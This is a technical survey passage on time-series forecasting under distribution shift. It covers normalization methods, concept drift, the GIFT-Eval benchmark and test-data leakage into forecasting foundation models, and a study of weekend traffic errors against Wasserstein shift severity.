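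This works for any change that multiplies the series by a positive constant or adds a constant to it, as long as the change affects both the whole window and the horizon. If traffic doubles just after the window ends, RevIN still forecasts 90 when the true count is 180. If traffic doubles halfway through the window, the window is 90, 110, 180, 220. Its rescaled values are about −1.1, −0.8, 0.6 and 1.3, a shape that never occurred in training.

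RevIN also can't correct a change in what follows a given window. If a new toll keeps some drivers at home the day after it starts, the rescaled window may look the same as before, and the forecast will then be the same too. RevIN can even remove useful information. If the road jams above 210 vehicles, a forecaster needs the actual level to anticipate the jam, but it receives the same four numbers at both levels.

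### Temporal shift and concept drift

Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, tested normalization against methods like IRM. Their forecasts of one target series also use exogenous features, which are other series recorded alongside it. They define temporal shift as a change in the distribution of the values, such as their mean or variance, while the link between features and target stays the same. Concept drift is a change in that link. For example, the target may at first rise when a feature rises, but later fall when it rises.

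They don't regard concept drift as a problem for a series without exogenous features. This is narrower than the usual notion of concept shift, which also covers a change in how a series depends on its own past, such as a new road toll might cause in traffic data.

Methods like IRM need domains, which most forecasting datasets lack. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the training period into segments of equal length and treated each segment as a domain. EIIL, which they also tested, infers the domains from the data instead. FOIL, which Liu and colleagues designed for forecasting in 2024, does the same. Invariant learning also assumes that the inputs contain everything that determines the target, but a lookback window seldom does, so FOIL adjusts its loss for unrecorded influences.

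Their own method, ShifTS, combines RevIN with a way to use future values of the exogenous features, which are known during training. ShifTS slides a window over the past and future of each feature and learns which stretches help to predict the target throughout the training period. It sums these stretches into a new feature, giving more weight to the more useful ones, and trains the forecaster to predict this feature along with the target. After training, the forecaster needs only past data because it uses its own prediction of the new feature.

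The comparison covers weekly numbers of patients with flu-like illness, daily exchange rates, and hourly readings from electricity transformers in two Chinese counties (ETTh1 and ETTh2). The forecaster is Crossformer, a transformer model without built-in normalization. The table gives the MSE on standardized data, averaged over four horizons that range from 24 to 60 weeks for flu and from 96 to 720 steps for the rest.

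| Method | Flu | Exchange rates | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| Group DRO | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.278 | 1.150 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| EIIL | 2.036 | 0.822 | 0.212 | 1.122 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| FOIL | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
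| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

RevIN alone reduced the error by 42% to 78%. IRM reduced it by 39% on flu, by less on the transformer data, and not at all on exchange rates. Adding IRM to RevIN made almost no difference. Changes in level and spread therefore seem to cause most of Crossformer's errors on these datasets. The results are only limited evidence against invariant learning, though, because the domains were equal segments of time, which are arbitrary. A segment may contain several conditions, or two segments may contain the same one.

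ShifTS had the lowest MSE on three of the four datasets, but most of its advantage over ERM comes from RevIN. Compared with RevIN alone, it reduced the error by 18% on flu, 11% on ETTh1, 5% on ETTh2 and 1% on exchange rates. SAN did best on exchange rates. It normalizes short slices of the series and predicts the mean and spread of future slices, so it can follow a level that keeps drifting after the lookback window ends. The choice of normalization mattered more on this dataset than the treatment of concept drift. When Zhao and colleagues replaced RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS, the error fell from 0.470 to 0.407, slightly below the 0.415 of SAN alone.

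ShifTS's gains with Crossformer are also larger than they would be with newer forecasters. PatchTST and iTransformer, two other transformer models, already normalize their inputs. ShifTS reduced iTransformer's MSE by about 14% on flu, 15% on exchange rates and 5% on each of the electricity transformer datasets, compared with 82%, 54% and around 70% for Crossformer.

The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the published averages have no error bars. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Fidel-TS*, note that the usual forecasting datasets, including the ETT series, mostly contain only tens of thousands of data points, too few to establish small improvements. The choice of datasets also favours normalization. Zhao and colleagues left out the popular traffic, electricity and weather data because those series are strongly periodic and shift little. Their comparison shows what helps when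 level and spread change, but not how often they change.

Some changes can't be predicted from a series' past values alone, so forecasting them requires outside information. Xu and colleagues tested FIATS, a forecaster that also takes text weather forecasts for the prediction period as input. On traffic speeds in New York, its MSE for the next 24 hours was 0.407, compared with 0.581 for the best model that used only past speeds. On data from California's power grid, however, FIATS did worse than the best model without text, with an MSE of 0.202 compared with 0.177.

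### New sensors or an unrelated dataset

Researchers can hold out whole series instead of a later period. Xu and colleagues distinguish the subjects of a dataset, such as individual road sensors, from its channels, the quantities recorded for each subject. Their New York dataset has 97 subjects and one channel, speed. They trained forecasters on some of the subjects and tested them on others, which imitates a city adding sensors to an existing network. In WOODS terms, every subject is a source domain.

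Earlier studies often tested generalization by training on one dataset and testing on an unrelated one. To compare the two designs, Xu and colleagues also trained the same forecasters on solar power output in Calgary and tested them on the held-out New York sensors. The table gives the MSE for forecasts of the next 24 hours and 720 hours (30 days) from the previous 360 hours. "Familiar" means tested on the sensors used in training, "new" means trained on other New York sensors and tested on the held-out ones, and "solar" means trained on solar power and tested on the held-out sensors.

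| Model | Familiar, 24 h | New, 24 h | Solar, 24 h | Familiar, 720 h | New, 720 h | Solar, 720 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.866 | 1.295 | 1.445 | 2.130 |
| GPT4TS | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.867 | 1.329 | 1.513 | 5.044 |
| PatchTST | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.835 | 1.275 | 1.424 | 1.549 |
| DLinear | 0.638 | 0.650 | 0.758 | 1.378 | 1.501 | 1.568 |
| FITS | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.763 | 1.457 | 1.602 | 1.890 |

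New sensors raised the error by only 2 to 4% for the next day and by 9 to 14% for the next 30 days. Without a mixed reference model, it isn't clear how much of this increase comes from the shift and how much from the new sensors being harder to forecast. Forecasters trained on solar power and those trained on other traffic sensors can be compared without this problem, because both were tested on the same sensors. Training on solar power gave errors 16 to 44% higher for the next day. For the next 30 days, GPT4TS, which is built on the language model GPT-2, had more than three times the error when trained on solar power.

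The choice of test also changes which model looks best. Models rank almost the same on new sensors as on familiar ones. Xu and colleagues report that the ranking is preserved, but one pair of neighbouring models swaps places at two of the four horizons they tested. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is at least 0.9 at every horizon. When the models are trained on solar power instead, the correlation with the ranking on familiar sensors is −0.8 for 24 hours, −0.6 for a week and 0.2 for the two longer horizons. At 24 hours, the simplest models, DLinear and FITS, come last on familiar sensors but first after training on solar power, probably because they had learned less that was specific to solar panels. The exact correlations mean little with only five models, some of whose scores differ by a thousandth, but the near reversal at 24 hours is too large for close scores to explain.

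The solar power and traffic speed datasets differ in size as well as subject. The full New York dataset has roughly ten times as many hourly values as the Calgary one, so some of the extra error may come from less training data. Xu and colleagues show this comparison for New York and report the same pattern in additional results.

An engineer extending a sensor network should choose a forecaster by its errors on held-out sensors, since ranking models on solar power data would lead to the wrong choice. Transfer between unrelated datasets is the more relevant test for someone with no past data for the target series or anything like it. Neither test measures how accurate a forecaster is when the city changes, because new sensors in the same city share its weather, holidays and commuting habits with the old ones.

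## GIFT-Eval and the leakage of test data into forecasting foundation models

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, forecasters trained on solar power did poorly on road traffic. Time-series foundation models are meant to avoid this problem. Developers train them once on a large and varied collection of series, and users apply them to new series without further training. GIFT-Eval is a widely used benchmark for such models. Its scores are hard to interpret because the training collections often contain the test data, or other series that reveal what happened in the test period. In small controlled experiments, leakage from these other series alone lowered forecast errors by 12 to 43%, but nobody has measured its effect in large models.

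### Forecasting a series never seen in training

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of values from a training series and predicts the values that follow. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error and repeats this with stretches from many other series. In a zero-shot test, the model forecasts a new series from its recent values, with its parameters unchanged. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that "zero-shot" means less here than for language models, because a language model can take on new kinds of task while a forecasting model only forecasts new series.

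A foundation model needs no training data from the series it forecasts, so researchers can hold out whole series, as WOODS does with source domains, and test for shift between series instead of only shift over time. Most evaluations of these models therefore use many series with a single time split each. The test values may be older than some of the training data from other series, which couldn't happen in real forecasting.

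### The data in GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains 23 test datasets with about 144,000 series. They cover seven domains (economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations) and ten frequencies, from one value every ten seconds to one a year. Forecast horizons range from 6 to 900 steps. The last 10% of each series is for testing, and models that need training on the series can use the rest. The benchmark has 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. The published average ranks imply that 32 of these use energy data and only four use sales data, so an overall score reflects performance on energy data much more than on sales data.

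The benchmark also comes with a separate pretraining corpus of 88 datasets and about 230 billion values, none of them from the test datasets. The corpus is less varied than its size suggests, because two collections of climate data supply almost nine tenths of the values. This share counts every recorded variable separately, which is how the listed sizes add up to roughly 230 billion.

### MASE and CRPS

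The original paper measured point forecasts by their percentage error, which explodes when a true value is close to zero. One model's percentage error on the energy data was about nine billion times that of a simple reference forecast. The code of the public leaderboard, Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval*, later switched to the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = [ (1/H) · Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| ] / [ (1/(T − m)) · Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

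The numerator is the model's average error over the H forecast steps. The denominator is the average error of a seasonal naive forecast over the T earlier values. This forecast repeats the value from one season (m steps) earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. Suppose it was off by 10 vehicles on average in the past. If a model predicts 104 and 112 vehicles and the true counts are 100 and 120, its average error is 6 and its MASE is 0.6.

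MASE makes busy and quiet roads comparable, but like MAE, it still doubles if traffic and the model's errors double after the forecast begins.

Many models also give a range of possible values, which the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates. The model states quantiles. For example, it should expect the true value to fall below its 10% quantile one time in ten. If q is the quantile for level α and y the true value, the loss is

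Λ(q, y) = α · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − α) · (q − y) if y < q

For each level, GIFT-Eval doubles the sum of these losses and divides it by the sum of the absolute true values. It then averages the results over the levels, such as the nine from 10% to 90%. The following invented example uses only three levels and a true value of 100.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | CRPS |
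|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and centred on the true value | 90 | 100 | 110 | 0.013 |
| Wide and centred on the true value | 60 | 100 | 140 | 0.053 |
| Narrow and too high | 118 | 120 | 122 | 0.189 |
| Wide and too high | 80 | 120 | 160 | 0.120 |

A narrow range improves the score if the forecast is about right and worsens it if the forecast is far off. The last two forecasts would have the same absolute error because both have a middle value of 120.

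To combine scores across datasets, GIFT-Eval divides each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same dataset. The leaderboard's code switched to averaging these ratios with the geometric mean. If a model has half the naive forecast's error on one dataset and twice its error on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, but their geometric mean is 1, so the two results cancel out.

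### Results with and without the leaked datasets

In 2024, foundation models were ahead only at short horizons. The table shows CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Aksu and colleagues trained and tuned PatchTST on each dataset's past data and tested the other three models zero-shot.

| Model | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.437 |
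| Moirai (large), from Salesforce | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.539 |
| Chronos (large), from Amazon | 0.586 | 0.751 | 0.621 |
| TimesFM, from Google | 0.645 | 0.814 | 0.654 |

The public versions of Moirai, Chronos and TimesFM had all been trained on some of the GIFT-Eval datasets. Aksu and colleagues could retrain only Moirai, whose training code was public, on their clean corpus, and they used the retrained versions in their main results. Chronos and TimesFM kept any advantage they had from the leaked data.

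They then compared the retrained Moirai with the original on the affected datasets. The original did better in most cases, and its advantage grew with the forecast horizon. Aksu and colleagues take this as a sign that foundation models can memorize their training data. Another possible reason is that removing an electricity dataset from the training data also removes examples of how electricity demand behaves in general, which a model may legitimately learn. The studies of CLIP's training data had the same problem.

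### The leading models in 2026

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (October 2026) compares newer models on eight groups of GIFT-Eval tasks. On the short-horizon tasks, TimesFM 3.0 had the lowest error in six groups and Datadog's Toto 2.0 in the other two. Averaged over the groups, the error of TimesFM 3.0 was about 63% of the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 64% for both Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2 and 72% for Moirai 2. The gaps between the top three models are small enough that a modest amount of leakage could determine their order.

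Disclosures about earlier models vary. The training data for the first Toto and for another model, TiRex, left out a solar dataset because of a suspected overlap with GIFT-Eval. The Sundial paper states that all overlaps were excluded but doesn't list them. Meyer and colleagues found that the first TimesFM had apparently been pretrained on a dataset of hourly traffic that also appeared in its reported evaluation.

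### Direct leakage through reused datasets

Meyer and colleagues identified 401 datasets used with 22 foundation models published up to January 2026. They recorded whether each model used a dataset for pretraining, for training and testing on different periods, or only for zero-shot tests. Only about 24 of the datasets (6%) were absent from every model's training data, so a fair comparison of all 22 models at once would be limited to those. Someone comparing two models can use any dataset that neither trained on, provided that both teams documented their data fully.

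Dataset names are little help in finding overlaps. Elecdemand, for example, is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with every value divided by 1,000. Many forecasting models rescale each input window, as in reversible instance normalization, which makes the inputs from both datasets practically the same. Conversely, two collections contain a ride-share dataset from the same year and cited source, but one has Uber trips and the other has Lyft trips.

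The solar dataset that made the Toto and TiRex teams suspicious has an especially complicated history. It began as one provider's simulated or recorded power data for all US states, then appeared in several collections.

| Collection | States | Time between values | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos's training data | All | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pretraining of Chronos |
| LSTNet repository | Alabama | – | Source for GIFT-Eval |
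| Monash repository | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pretraining of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Testing |

A search for identical values would miss some of this overlap. If solar output was 12 megawatts in one five-minute interval and 14 in the next, the ten-minute average is 13, which may not appear in the original series. Developers disagree about whether averaged versions of a series count as the same data. Meyer and colleagues argue that they should, because a model that has learned the broad course of a series at one frequency can recognize it at another.

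### Indirect leakage through the 2020 stock market crash

Removing every copy of a test series from the training data still leaves other series that moved with it. Meyer and colleagues give the example of the German stock index DAX and the American S&P 500, which both crashed in early 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on the DAX through 2020 has learned how the first losses continued. If it then receives the first losses of the S&P 500, it can predict a similar crash, although it never trained on that index. A forecaster in February 2020 couldn't have used the DAX values for March, because they didn't exist yet.

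To measure this, they trained a small transformer on 484 series. Seven were stock indices, including the DAX, and the rest were unrelated to the stock market. In one version of the training data, the stock series ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through December 2020. Neither version contained the S&P 500, which was the test series. The table gives the mean absolute error in index points, averaged over ten random seeds.

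| Test period in 2020 | Stock data to 2019 | Stock data to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May | about 217 | about 190 |
| After 1 May | 108.7 | 108.3 |

The extra year of stock data, less than 1% of the training values, lowered the error by about 12% during the crash and hardly at all afterwards. One crash and ten seeds are too little evidence to call the result unambiguous, as Meyer and colleagues do. The model with the extra data won eight of the ten runs, and it would win at least eight about 5% of the time even if neither version had an advantage. The training indices also included the Dow Jones, whose large American companies are mostly in the S&P 500 too. Part of the leakage may therefore have come from nearly the same stocks rather than from a foreign market.

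Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with public transport in Madrid that showed a larger effect. Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro ridership in 2024 with models trained on bus, road and train data. The error was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period and 248 when they extended into it, a reduction of 43%. Almost all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is close to a worst case.

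Meyer and colleagues expect larger models to be more susceptible to leakage, since they can memorize more and train on more series. But each related series also makes up a smaller share of a larger training collection, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect in real foundation models remains largely unknown.

### Selection of test datasets

Even without leakage, the choice of test datasets can decide which model looks best. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods, from classical statistical methods to neural networks, on 13 datasets. Most papers in the field use only three to six. If a paper reported only the four datasets most favorable to a given method, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first, and ten (77%) could come in the top three.

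There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a method counts towards the 46% if it wins on any one of those combinations. The result shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing datasets, not that 46% of published claims are wrong. Roque and colleagues also found that testing on six datasets instead of three lowered the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. They didn't test foundation models, but they found that neural networks were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than classical methods were.

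*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point about classification with a deliberately silly method that compares two series after deleting the first quarter of each. The method beat the ordinary comparison on all 20 datasets that its inventors chose to report, but not on the archive as a whole.

With a fixed benchmark such as GIFT-Eval, the developers of a new model cannot choose the test datasets, but the benchmark's own selection still affects the ranking, as with its heavy weight on energy. Avoiding leakage can make the ranking depend even more on which datasets are included, because fewer remain after researchers drop the contaminated ones.

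### Holding out both the series and the period

Meyer and colleagues propose two rules. First, the test series must be new, so that no model could have trained on copies of them. Second, to prevent leakage through related series such as the DAX, every test value must be later than the latest training value of any model in the comparison. If one model's training data end in June 2025 and another's in March 2026, the test can begin in April 2026 at the earliest.

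The second rule moves the start of the test forward whenever a model with newer training data joins the comparison. The test period may then be too short to cover a whole year, and scores from earlier rounds aren't directly comparable. Developers must also report truthfully when their training data end.

### Fresh and live data

Other benchmarks use data that are unlikely to be in any training collection. According to Meyer and colleagues, TempusBench takes 48 forecasting tasks from sources that no known pretraining corpus includes. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 fresh datasets with 98 tasks. Such data are fresh only for a limited time, because the next model can train on them once they are public. A new source also doesn't prevent indirect leakage if its values come from a period that the training data cover. For example, newly published bus counts from 2020 would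 still reflect the pandemic.

Fidel-TS, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, draws on live sources with restricted access, which can keep supplying new values. *Impermanent* (2026) collects each forecast before the true values exist, scores it when they arrive, and repeats this at regular cutoffs. This rules out both kinds of leakage, whatever the developers disclose, as long as nobody can change a forecast afterwards. However, a fair test of forecasts for the next year takes a year, and results from a few quiet months reveal little about how well a model would forecast during a crash.

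### Audits for memorized data

An audit tries to find out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given dataset. A low forecast error isn't enough, because a regular daily pattern is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead train the model a little further on the suspect dataset. They expect a model that already knows the data to improve quickly with only small changes to its parameters. If ℓ₀ is the loss at the start, ℓₜ the loss after t rounds and wₜ the distance that the parameters have moved, the efficiency of this adaptation is

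aₜ = [ (ℓ₀ − ℓₜ) / ℓ₀ ] / wₜ

If a model's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.6 while its parameters move by 2 units, its efficiency is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If another model without such pretraining needs 8 units for the same improvement, its efficiency is only 0.05, and the difference is a sign of leakage. The audit makes such comparisons with four reference models to account for datasets that are easy for all models. A simple classifier turns the results into a score, and the audit flags a dataset only if its score is higher than that of every clean dataset used to set the threshold.

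The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 60% on six foundation models and 137 datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaked datasets flagged and the share of clean ones cleared, so guessing would give 50%. The loss before further training gave 53%. Li and colleagues describe the detection scores as modest. Their labels come from the developers' documentation, so a dataset used in training but not disclosed would count as clean. The reference models also differ greatly from the audited ones in size and design, which affects how far parameters move for reasons unrelated to leakage.

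Li and colleagues also applied the audit to the 50 datasets of *It's TIME*, which Qiao and colleagues collected after the six models were released. It cleared 97.3% of the 300 combinations of model and dataset, which Li and colleagues take as support for the benchmark's freshness. This result shows that false alarms are rare on these datasets. It doesn't show that the audit would have caught a leak, since an audit that never flagged anything would have cleared 100%. The audit also isn't designed to detect what a model learned about the S&P 500 from the DAX, because it only checks whether the model trained on a given dataset.

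## Traffic forecasts on weekends and the measurement of shift severity

Fresh test data ensure that a forecasting model hasn't already seen the answers, but they don't show which changes will make its forecasts worse. A common way to judge this is to measure the distance between the new readings and the old ones, and treat a larger distance as a more severe shift. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested this approach on road traffic with two time-series foundation models. The distance did not identify the conditions in which the models did worse. The largest increase in error came on weekends in San Diego, even though the weekend shift had the smallest distance of the three shifts in that dataset.

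### Three shifts in three traffic datasets

METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record traffic speed every five minutes, at 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. LargeST-SD records the number of vehicles every 15 minutes at 716 sensors in San Diego. Bishi and colleagues used the published versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 without further training. Each model received the last 512 values from a sensor and forecast the next 12, which cover one hour in the speed datasets and three hours in LargeST-SD.

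For every dataset, the researchers compared a reference condition with a shifted one in three ways:

- weekdays with weekends
- peak hours (7 to 10 and 16 to 19) with off-peak hours
- most of the sensors with a group from one part of the region, chosen by sorting the sensors into five clusters by location

They measured the effect of each shift by the relative change in mean absolute error (MAE):

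Δ = MAE_shifted / MAE_reference − 1

The experiment measures how much the error varies between conditions of use, since its reference condition is not the training data. The pretraining data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM aren't public but almost certainly include many weekends, so the experiment doesn't show how the models perform on something absent from their training. The models may also have trained on these datasets, but such leakage would probably lower the error in both conditions.

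Five other forecasters serve as baselines. DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and STAEformer are neural networks that are trained on each dataset's past data and use the connections between sensors. The historical average predicts the typical past value for that time, and ARIMA is a classical statistical model that extrapolates from recent values.

### Wasserstein-1 distance

The main severity score is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length, one sorts both, pairs the values in order and averages the absolute differences. The general formula is

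W₁(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |F_μ⁻¹(u) − F_ν⁻¹(u)| du

where F_μ⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the readings in μ lie. In this invented example, a road has four vehicle counts a day.

| Day | Morning | Midday | Evening | Night | W₁ from the ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 140 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 more vehicles at all times | 190 | 110 | 150 | 70 | 50 |
| Rush at midday | 60 | 140 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

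The last day has the same four counts as the first, but in a different order, so the distance between them is zero. However, a forecaster that predicts the usual morning rush would be off by 80 vehicles both in the morning and at midday.

Bishi and colleagues computed the distance for each sensor and averaged the results. They compared each held-out sensor with all the remaining sensors combined. They also tried two other scores, the difference between the means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

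### Errors in the nine settings

The table shows the distance and the change in error for each setting. The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for LargeST-SD, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | W₁ | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
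| METR-LA | Held-out sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Held-out sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Held-out sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In seven of the nine settings, the error stayed about level or fell. The held-out sensors in METR-LA were one of the two exceptions, but their data seem harder to predict, because the historical average lost even more accuracy on them than the foundation models did.

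In LargeST-SD, every baseline had a lower error on weekends than over the whole test period. The historical average had a weekend MAE of 21.57 vehicles, lower than TimesFM at 23.82 and Chronos-2 at 26.14. Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on weekdays but fifth on weekends, so choosing a model by its weekday results could mean picking one that does worse on weekends than the historical average.

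The error rose mostly on Saturdays, by 67% for Chronos-2 and 34% for TimesFM. On Sundays, it rose by 2% for Chronos-2 and fell by 10% for TimesFM. The length of the input may explain the difference. In LargeST-SD, 512 values cover 128 hours, so from 8 a.m. on Saturday the input reaches back only to Monday and contains no data from the previous weekend. By Sunday, the input includes Saturday's traffic.

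The size of the effect is uncertain because the test period has few weekends. When Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days, the 95% interval for the increase ran from 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and from −2% to 20% for TimesFM. The TimesFM interval includes zero, so that increase could be due to chance.

The spatial results also depend on the number of clusters used to group the sensors. With other numbers of clusters, the error for the held-out sensors in LargeST-SD rose instead of falling, which left six of the nine settings without a loss in accuracy. The results also vary with the metric. During off-peak hours in LargeST-SD, Chronos-2's MAE fell by a third, but its error relative to traffic volume rose by 63% because few vehicles are on the road at those times.

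Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). With so few settings, a correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation is negative because of the off-peak hours, which have the largest distance in every dataset and a much lower error. Without them, the correlation calculated from the table is about +0.14. When the researchers measured each model's loss relative to the historical average, to allow for easier and harder periods, the correlation was +0.02. There is therefore no sign that a larger distance means more harm, but a moderate relationship is still possible. The weekends in LargeST-SD are stronger evidence against relying on the score, because an engineer who investigated shifts in order of distance, starting with the largest, would have reached them last.

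### Why a change of level can be harmless

Chronos-2 and TimesFM both rescale their inputs, much as RevIN does. Let m(x) be the mean of an input window x and s(x) its standard deviation. Such a forecaster has the form

f(x) = s(x) · g(z) + m(x), with z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

where g stands for everything the network does with the rescaled values z. Now multiply the whole window by a positive number a and add a number b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x), so z stays the same:

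((ax + b) − (a·m(x) + b)) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x) = z

The new forecast is therefore

f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g(z) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b

This property is called affine equivariance. Suppose a forecaster predicts 95 vehicles and the true count is 100. If every count, past and future, rises by 50, it predicts 145 and the true count is 150, so the error is still 5. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the original and shifted counts is 50. If every count rose by 500 instead, the distance would be 500 and the error would still be 5.

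If traffic instead falls by half, the forecast is 47.5 and the true count is 50, so the error also halves. The distance from the earlier readings can be large even when the MAE improves.

Bishi and colleagues confirmed the property on the published models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to a window changed the model's error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding in low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM's deviations were negligible.

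The proof shows that a large distance can be harmless, but it probably explains only part of the traffic results, because it requires the whole input and the values to be forecast to change in the same way. An input window covers at least 42 hours, so it contains both peak and off-peak traffic, and rescaling doesn't remove the difference between them. On a Saturday in San Diego, the input is mostly weekday traffic and the target is weekend traffic. The researchers also computed the distances on rescaled windows, which should have helped if level and scale were the only problem, but the correlation was still negative, at −0.56. A simpler explanation for the off-peak results is that traffic is easier to forecast at those hours. The historical average also did better then in all three datasets.

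### Distances between whole datasets

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, found a clear relationship between dataset distance and forecasting error. They took 30 datasets, including electricity use, exchange rates, web visits and COVID-19 deaths, and scaled the values to between 0 and 1. From each dataset they drew 20,000 windows of 48 values and computed the windows' mean and covariance. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between normal distributions with these parameters. This distance has the same formula as the Fréchet distance that Deng and Zheng used for image features. For forecasters trained on a traffic or an electricity dataset and tested on others, the correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60.

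Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured the distance from a model's training data to an unrelated dataset. The traffic study used two sets of readings from the same roads or the same region, neither of which was the model's training data. A score that distinguishes exchange-rate data from web-visit data may be too coarse to distinguish Saturday traffic from Tuesday traffic.

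The distances also differ in how they handle temporal patterns. The covariance of a 48-value window captures these patterns because it measures how each value varies with the others. The Wasserstein-1 distance in the traffic study ignores the order of the readings, as in the example with the midday rush.

Bishi and colleagues add that large differences in level and scale between datasets could contribute strongly to the distances between them. Scaling to the range from 0 to 1 reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. One dataset of weekly web visits has a mean of about 7,300 and a maximum of 120 million, so almost all its scaled values are close to zero. If the losses are computed on this scale, almost any forecaster will have tiny errors on such a dataset, and part of the correlation may come from the spread of the scaled values rather than from how hard they are to forecast. Even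 taken at face value, a linear correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in loss, which is enough for a first guess about which datasets suit a model but not for predicting its error on any one of them.

### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

Bishi and colleagues tried test-time adaptation, retraining, and choosing a model by the date. The table shows the weekend MAE on LargeST-SD. The figures for Graph WaveNet are averages over three training runs.

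| Forecaster | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 with test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| TimesFM, unchanged | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet trained on all weekdays | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet trained on a smaller set of weekdays | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet trained only on weekends | 15.60 |
| Graph WaveNet trained on a small sample of all days | 15.35 |
| Choice by timestamp | 21.57 |

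Their adapter, TTRA, adds a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2. It takes one training step on each new input, without using later values. The researchers had learned the starting weights from weekday data. The adapter lowered the quantile loss (the loss behind the CRPS metric) by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% on weekends, probably because a Saturday's input still consists mostly of weekdays, so the training step fits the model further to weekdays. The researchers had registered a prediction that TTRA would remove at least 10% of the extra weekend error, and they report that the prediction failed.

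Shorter inputs didn't solve the problem either. With 48 hours of input instead of 128, TimesFM's weekend error fell slightly to 23.11 and Chronos-2's rose to 26.80. With 24 hours, both did much worse. An input longer than a week would be a more direct test, because it would always include the previous Saturday.

Retraining helped only when the training data contained weekends. The last three Graph WaveNet models in the table had training sets of the same size, so the difference between about 15 and 29 vehicles can't come from the amount of data. This agrees with the CLIP experiments that removed drawings from the training data.

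The researchers also gave the weekday-trained Graph WaveNet the same kind of rescaling as the foundation models. Δ, the relative increase in error from weekdays to weekends, shrank from 43% to 26%, but weekend MAE rose to 27.85. Δ apparently shrank only because the model also became less accurate on weekdays, so Δ alone would make the change look like an improvement.

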